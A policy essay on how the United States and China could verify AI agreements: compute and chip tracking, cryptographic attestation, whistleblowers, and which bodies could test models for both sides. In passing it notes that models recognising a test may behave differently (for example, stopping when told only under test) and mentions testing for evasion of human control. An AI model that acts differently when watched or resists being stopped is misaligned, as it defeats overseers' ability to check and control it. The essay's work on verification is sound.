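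The accounting also has to include every data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses evidence that outsiders can detect a hidden site with computing power equivalent to 10,000 H100 chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, which doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Researchers have done little work on sites whose owners actively conceal them, and developers may also learn to spread training across many small sites.

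Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret buildings, since few companies make advanced chips and inspectors could follow them from the factory. Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras without new technology. Chips could also report their own location, and distant servers would check it by timing the replies, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

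Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks that could be in place in about a year, covering where exported American chips are, who uses them and for what. They think these checks could later support international agreements. But export checks would give Washington some information about Chinese data centres without giving Beijing any about American ones.

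The remaining method is to ask people, since training a large model takes a staff and any of them might talk. If 20 people knew about a hidden model and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. This assumes that they decide independently, which a loyal or frightened team would not do. An employee who reported a national AI project to the rival government could go to prison as a spy, so a treaty would have to make such reports legal and protect the people who make them.

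| Means | Declared model | Agreed test | Honest run | Unaltered score | No hidden model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Enclave with attestation | Yes, if the doubter trusts the chip | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rerun on a machine both sides trust | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accounting for computing power | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
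| Interviews and whistleblowers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### How much of this is ready?

The fullest catalogue of these methods comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the job into checking what a state declares and checking that it has left nothing out, and they propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job if states built it fully:

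- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes are ready to use and that the methods relying on people could give some assurance with little preparation. How much is unclear, because it depends on how loyal a cheater's accomplices are and how well they lie. Until research makes substantial progress, states could probably get around the chip features, interception devices and sensors. All six layers apply to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a small but dangerous model could escape them.

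Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view in November 2024. They found that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but thought that inspections could begin at once and that intrusive access could often substitute for missing technology. They doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government, and estimated that one type of secure add-on processor for those chips would take less than two years to design and test.

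Harack, Trager and colleagues were more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), even though they made harsher assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that treaties would have to cover even secret military and intelligence work. They still concluded that states, though not yet able to verify rules on data-centre computing, could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their plan needs purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they could check sensitive records without revealing them. They expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify.

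The five years of serious effort have barely begun. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, reported that no AI verification technology was mature and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world were working on it. The pilots are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system the engineering firm is building that reruns computations on one rack of chips. The startup Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack its verification devices in a research cluster, and the team publishes its results even when unflattering.

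The newest assessment is also the most relevant to Washington and Beijing, because Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, turns broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, then sets out three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods above, inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, hashes and zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and monitored data centres under infrastructure. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry.

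These estimates agree partly because the same few people produced them. Brundage helped write the reports by Baker, Harack and Trask, and Scher also worked on Harack's. A sceptical official should treat them as the considered view of a small field in which most people want verification to work.

### Can proof come before trust?

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues against the usual advice that governments should rebuild trust before they cooperate. Dong points out that Cold War arms control used seismic stations, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. Dong wants scientists from both countries to do the same for AI, with tests that third parties can repeat, records that show any tampering, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's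 weights.

This has good historical support. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War made more agreements possible, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Even with this method, Dong expects the two countries to keep arguing about where to draw red lines and where test data should come from. Models that recognise a test may behave differently, so Dong wants verification to be continuous.

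The argument is weakest on who makes the chips. Dong complains that Beijing can't separate evaluations based on closed American models from the interests of American companies. The same is true of an attestation from an Intel or NVIDIA chip. Trask and colleagues accept that users have to trust the chip's maker for the lowest layers of its software, which are secret. They point out that these layers are identical for every customer, so whoever operates the machine can't use them to target one victim. That limits what a cloud company could do, but Beijing might worry that the maker had left a weakness in every chip.

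A Chinese chip would only reverse the problem. Beijing would believe the chip's attestation about Alder's model, but Alder would fear that the chip would leak the model to Beijing. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this conflict but are still too slow for long tests, and the sealed room with each side's own devices exists only as a draft.

Undeclared models are a harder problem for Dong's argument. Cryptography can show that a party used the data it committed to, but that helps little if it committed to the wrong model. A commentary in Lawfare therefore goes too far in claiming that privacy-preserving methods let one party be certain that the other ran the correct code on the correct data. IFP, which favours building verification technology, leaves the search for unreported data centres to intelligence agencies. An agency's finding may satisfy its own government, but others can't check it,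 as the dispute over the alleged Chinese nuclear test showed.

Proof also requires someone to let the other side's devices and guards into the data centre, which takes a political decision even if it doesn't take trust. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on intrusive checks for underground nuclear tests, so their test ban left those tests out, as War on the Rocks recounts. A first AI agreement might likewise cover only what each side can check without entering the other's buildings, which would leave out most of what matters about a model.

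The United States and the Soviet Union did better in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) treats this Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent for rivals who develop their methods together. In 1990, the United States ratified a treaty limiting underground tests that it had signed in 1974. The experiment supports Dong's order of events, though it took place during a political thaw.

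An AI version could start with harmless models on a small cluster. IFP proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about their computers and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. The same report recommends tighter controls on chips for China and more spying on Chinese developers, so Beijing would be unlikely to trust an invitation from IFP. But if Chinese and American teams both took part, each government would learn, without opening a real data centre, how easily its own engineers could fool the system.

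## Who could evaluate for both the United States and China?

Somebody would have to run a cheating contest between Chinese and American engineers, or a sealed room for rerunning each other's computations. The main questions about any candidate are whether both governments would let it in, whether it can test a frontier model well, who controls it, and whether anything like it already exists.

### Neither government has an obvious counterpart

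The first difficulty is domestic, since neither government has an evaluator with clear authority over frontier AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In both countries, the expertise to test models and the power to make decisions mostly belong to different people.

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it works by voluntary agreement and can't stop a release. An executive order in June 2026 put national security agencies in charge of a new benchmark for dangerous hacking ability. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before a release. The benchmark is useless for a deal with China because it is classified, and Beijing can't agree to a threshold it isn't allowed to see.

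The American evaluator is also short of money. It gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). METR's donors committed about seven times that $10 million in six months.

China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and doesn't test models itself, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do.

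Asia Society blames this gap for the failure of an earlier attempt. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, mostly between diplomats and White House security staff, and the channel did not continue under the next American president. The failure may have been partly bureaucratic, but the new administration also had political reasons to drop its predecessor's project, and we can't tell from one case how much each mattered.

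### Each side tests its own models

The least intrusive option is for each country to test its own models and tell the other how. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, so each government should reduce the risks of its own models out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two would also share what they learn about emerging threats and about testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control.

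Some of that knowledge would help a rival build the ability as well as test for it. Sheehan would share only what improves safety much more than capability. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25% safer and 2% more capable. Where technical details are too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach.

Sheehan doesn't expect either side to trust the other. If Chinese officials say they take a risk very seriously, the Americans shouldn't take their word for it, but a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. An official who has never run a test will struggle to discuss its failures. But these conversations reveal competence more than conduct. A laboratory can know how to test for a dangerous ability, find it, and not report it. In the lake example, the two villages would share advice on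 measuring nets, but each would still count its own fish.

Under a shared protocol, both countries would run the same tasks, with the same computing budget and scoring rules, and report the results. Their scores would then be comparable, but each country would still have to trust the other to report honestly.

Washington's stated position is close to Sheehan's. Bessent wants to share test methods and said on 10 November that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

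Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more sceptical. According to VOA, he said the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. McGuire still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks, so his doubts count much more against a joint inspectorate than against an exchange of test methods.

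Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security, wants the two countries to agree on common terms for the risks before they write rules. The idea has some merit. Asia Society warns that the talks could go nowhere if one side uses "AI safety" to mean cyber defence and the other uses it to mean access to models for testing. They could start from China's official 2025 framework, which grades AI risks, including loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But negotiators can argue about definitions for years, which would suit a government that wanted to avoid rules.

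### A joint team

Rivals have inspected each other before without a neutral party. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Magna, Utah. The treaty let them stay for up to 13 years. They learned little about how the factories worked because they mostly checked whether anything leaving the gate was big enough to be a banned missile, whereas an AI tester has to use the model itself.

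American export rules are an obstacle to a joint team. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used them this year to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, for fear that adversaries would jailbreak it. Such an order would prevent a joint team's Chinese members from using the model. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the strongest members of CnAISDA, is also on a US trade blacklist, which would make it awkward to include its staff.

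Each side also suspects the other's motives. Chinese researchers correctly say that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, but Washington can easily take that as a bid for American technology. American companies give government testers access to their models, which Beijing can take as a sign that the companies have joined the national security state.

A joint team would have the best chance on dangers that neither government wants to spread. The US nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society thinks that weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange. Hacking would be a harder subject because of American complaints about Chinese cyber operations. The best nuclear testers in both countries work on the most secret material, so a team would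 have to begin with questions that neither side classifies.

### The international network and the UN panel

The network of government AI institutes, now called NAAIMES, has the strongest record of testing across borders. China isn't a member, and most members are aligned with the United States. If China asked to join, the members would have to decide whether to share test methods with a country whose models several of them are assessing. CnAISDA would be the natural applicant, but it is itself a network with no testing staff of its own, while the members are testing agencies.

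The UN has a wider membership but does much less testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, separate from the advisory board that wrote about verification. The panel's 40 members, who include Americans and Chinese, serve as individuals and summarise existing research in an annual report. The panel has no laboratory and no right to examine anyone's model. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026 and lost by 117 votes to 2.

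Even so, the panel could do the narrower job of reviewing the methods of two national evaluators and saying whether their results are comparable. That takes expertise but no access to secrets. Washington would have to drop its objection first, or at least let American scientists answer the panel's questions.

### An agency like the IAEA

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. Such an agency would be the most capable candidate, because it could hire its own staff and work full time.

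The IAEA is a weaker precedent than it appears. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States and China as nuclear powers, so the agency has never had a general right to inspect their programmes. Each country gives the agency a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which of them to visit. Full inspections are for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency with the same rules could fully inspect other countries but not the United States and China, the two that matter most.

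Setting up an international agency would also take time. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, it opened in 1957, and its first inspections came in the early 1960s. The White House still rejects any global authority over AI, and Beijing hasn't offered to admit inspectors.

A disaster could change these positions quickly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis might open the way to stronger international rules, and that governments should prepare treaty texts and agreed red lines now. This is sensible and takes few resources. The preparation should include test methods, since a treaty drafted in a week will be vague about measurement unless the methods already exist.

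### China's organisation

In July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will be based. Its stated purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke warmly of it at the launch.

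Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 WAICO founders, including Russia, as countries of the Global South. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union joined. In November China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

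American officials are unlikely to accept WAICO as an evaluator. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and wants to set norms through it. Iran, which joined in August, used its first summit to condemn American and Israeli use of AI in the war on Iran, as the Tehran Times reported in *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Nothing public suggests that WAICO plans to test models. Its early promises are about training and access to AI for poorer countries, and many of its members may value those more than evaluation.

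### Neutral states, and Britain's offer

Singapore is the most plausible neutral tester. Its AI safety institute has taken part in all the joint exercises and in Google's double-blind pilot, and in 2025 Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities. But it also signed Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and AI equipment against China. Beijing could trust the institute's honesty and still wonder what Singapore's government would do under American pressure.

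Switzerland has the older reputation for neutrality. It hosted the 2024 talks, and its laboratories have tested samples for the IAEA and the OPCW, but it has much less experience of testing frontier AI. Russia also stopped regarding Switzerland as neutral after the Swiss adopted EU sanctions in 2022, much as the Tigers stopped regarding most of the Nordic monitors in Sri Lanka as neutral.

Britain does not claim to be neutral, but it has the best-equipped government evaluator and wants the role. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that the prime minister is pitching the country as an honest broker. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), one of the compact's four guardrails is that "independent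 experts can check developers are managing those risks". Burnham is also offering other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise.

Britain set a precedent as host of its 2023 AI summit, where it persuaded the United States, China, Brazil and India, among others, to sign a joint commitment. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) called this a major diplomatic achievement. But signing a statement of concern is much easier than admitting a tester, and Beijing has seen the institute publish an assessment of a Chinese model jointly with CAISI.

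Washington may be the larger obstacle. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", the Associated Press reported. By late November he had announced guardrails with Xi, but described them as something for "the two of us", according to KJZZ. The remark was offhand, but it leaves little room for a British evaluator. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says few people know what form the compact will take, and that Burnham will probably start with private talks when he takes over the G20 from Trump in Miami this month.

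### Private non-profit evaluators

METR has more access to an American developer than any foreign government is likely to get, and it is not an arm of the US government. Beijing might still distrust it because its donors are mostly Western and include the British government's AI institute. No Chinese developer has announced a comparable arrangement with METR.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that compares the risks of models from both countries, knows people on both sides. But American officials would question, with reason, whether a Chinese non-profit could publish a finding that embarrassed a national champion, whatever its staff intended.

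METR and a Chinese evaluator could work as a pair, like the testers Alder and Birch nominate. Access to closed models would again be difficult, because the companies control it and export rules may forbid it.

| Candidate | Would both admit it? | Skill at testing | Who controls it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tests to a shared protocol | Probably | Good on both sides, but scattered | Each government | Only the separate tests |
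| Joint US–Chinese team | Not for closed models | High, if both send their best | Both, each with a veto | No, though missile inspections are a precedent |
| Network of AI institutes | The US is a member; China is not | The best record of joint testing | Ten members, mostly US allies | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | China probably; the US voted against its members | Reviews research only | UN General Assembly | Yes |
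| Agency like the IAEA | The US would refuse; China is unclear | Would have to build it | Member states | No |
| WAICO | China leads it; the US has not joined | None shown | Members, with China as host | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Neutral state | Possibly | Moderate in Singapore, little in Switzerland | Its own government | Singapore has an institute |
| Britain | The US in part; China doubtful | High | British government | Yes |
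| Non-profit evaluators | Some US companies; no known Chinese one | High, with few staff | Donors, with companies controlling access | Yes |

The candidates in the table that can test well belong to or depend on one camp, while those with wide membership can't test. Self-testing to a shared protocol is the only option both governments would probably accept now, but it gives a suspicious rival the least assurance.

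### What if each side has its own evaluator?

Both countries may end up with a friendly international body. Election observation has had this problem for decades, because governments choose whom to invite.

Before Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, the government refused to accept the head of the EU's observer mission, and the EU withdrew its team. Commonwealth observers concluded that conditions had not allowed voters to express their will freely. South Africa's official observers called the result legitimate, and President Robert Mugabe's supporters could quote them.

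A friendly verdict can also come from a respectable source. After Azerbaijan's 2013 presidential election, the OSCE's election office rated the count bad or very bad at 58% of the polling stations where it observed counting. A delegation from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's assembly praised the same election's "free, fair and transparent electoral process". An independent inquiry later found strong suspicions that some members of the Council's assembly had engaged in corruption in Azerbaijan's favour, but it reported in 2018, too late to help people decide at the time of the election which observers to believe.

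A second opinion does not always create confusion. In November 2004, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, endorsed a Ukrainian presidential run-off that the OSCE's observers had condemned. Ukrainians had plenty of their own evidence, and their Supreme Court annulled the result within two weeks.

The lake example shows why a country might invite a friendly observer. When the schoolteacher reports a violation, an outsider's belief that the north cheated rises from 20% to 67%. Suppose the north then brings in a second observer, who reports no violation. If the outsider thinks the two observers are equally honest and skilled and make mistakes independently, that belief should fall to 31%. If the outsider knows that the second observer always clears the north, it should stay at 67%. If the outsider thinks there is an even chance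 that the second observer is biased in this way, it should be about 56%. The north therefore gains most among people who don't know the observers, and in most disputes that is nearly everyone.

Rival AI evaluators could easily do the same. If the network's members found that a Chinese model helped people build weapons, a body in Shanghai could publish a reassuring assessment within a week. A company that disliked one auditor could hire another, and neither the company nor the Shanghai body would need to lie. British and American evaluators already disagree honestly about how far DeepSeek lags, even though their countries are allies, so a partisan result wouldn't stand out.

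AI evaluators have one advantage over election observers because critics can repeat a test but not a past election. A rule that a body's findings count only if it gives its critics its tasks and transcripts would guard against most overly favorable assessments of open-weight models, but not of closed ones.

Competing evaluators could even be useful under that rule. If a Chinese-led body and an American-led body tested the same model and both found it dangerous, the developer could not cite one to dispute the other.

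### The smallest arrangement

Both governments have publicly accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, and both say humans must stay in control of AI. Bessent has added the exchange of testing methods. Neither government has accepted foreign testers in its laboratories, a neutral referee or binding limits, so the smallest useful arrangement has to work without them.

Each government would name one laboratory. CAISI is the obvious American choice, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a reasonable Chinese one, since it already tests models from both countries. The laboratories would write a single test together. A good first subject would be whether an AI agent stops when a person tells it to, because that fits what both governments say they want and would do little to make anyone's model more capable.

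Both laboratories would then run the test on the same two models, one American and one Chinese, whose weights anyone can download. They would exchange full transcripts and account for every difference in the scores before publishing. This would probably take two rivals longer than it took the American, British and Singaporean institutes in 2024. Afterwards each would run the test on its own country's best closed model and tell the other the result.

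Each side would have to take the other's word for that last result, and models that recognise a test might be more likely to stop when told to than they would be in real use. The earlier steps would be harder to fake, because each laboratory could rerun the other's work. They would also show whether American and Chinese testers can get the same score from the same model. Any neutral evaluator would need to know that before testing a secret model.

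None of this requires a treaty or a new organisation. Trump and Xi could begin by each instructing one laboratory, and they are expected to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami.
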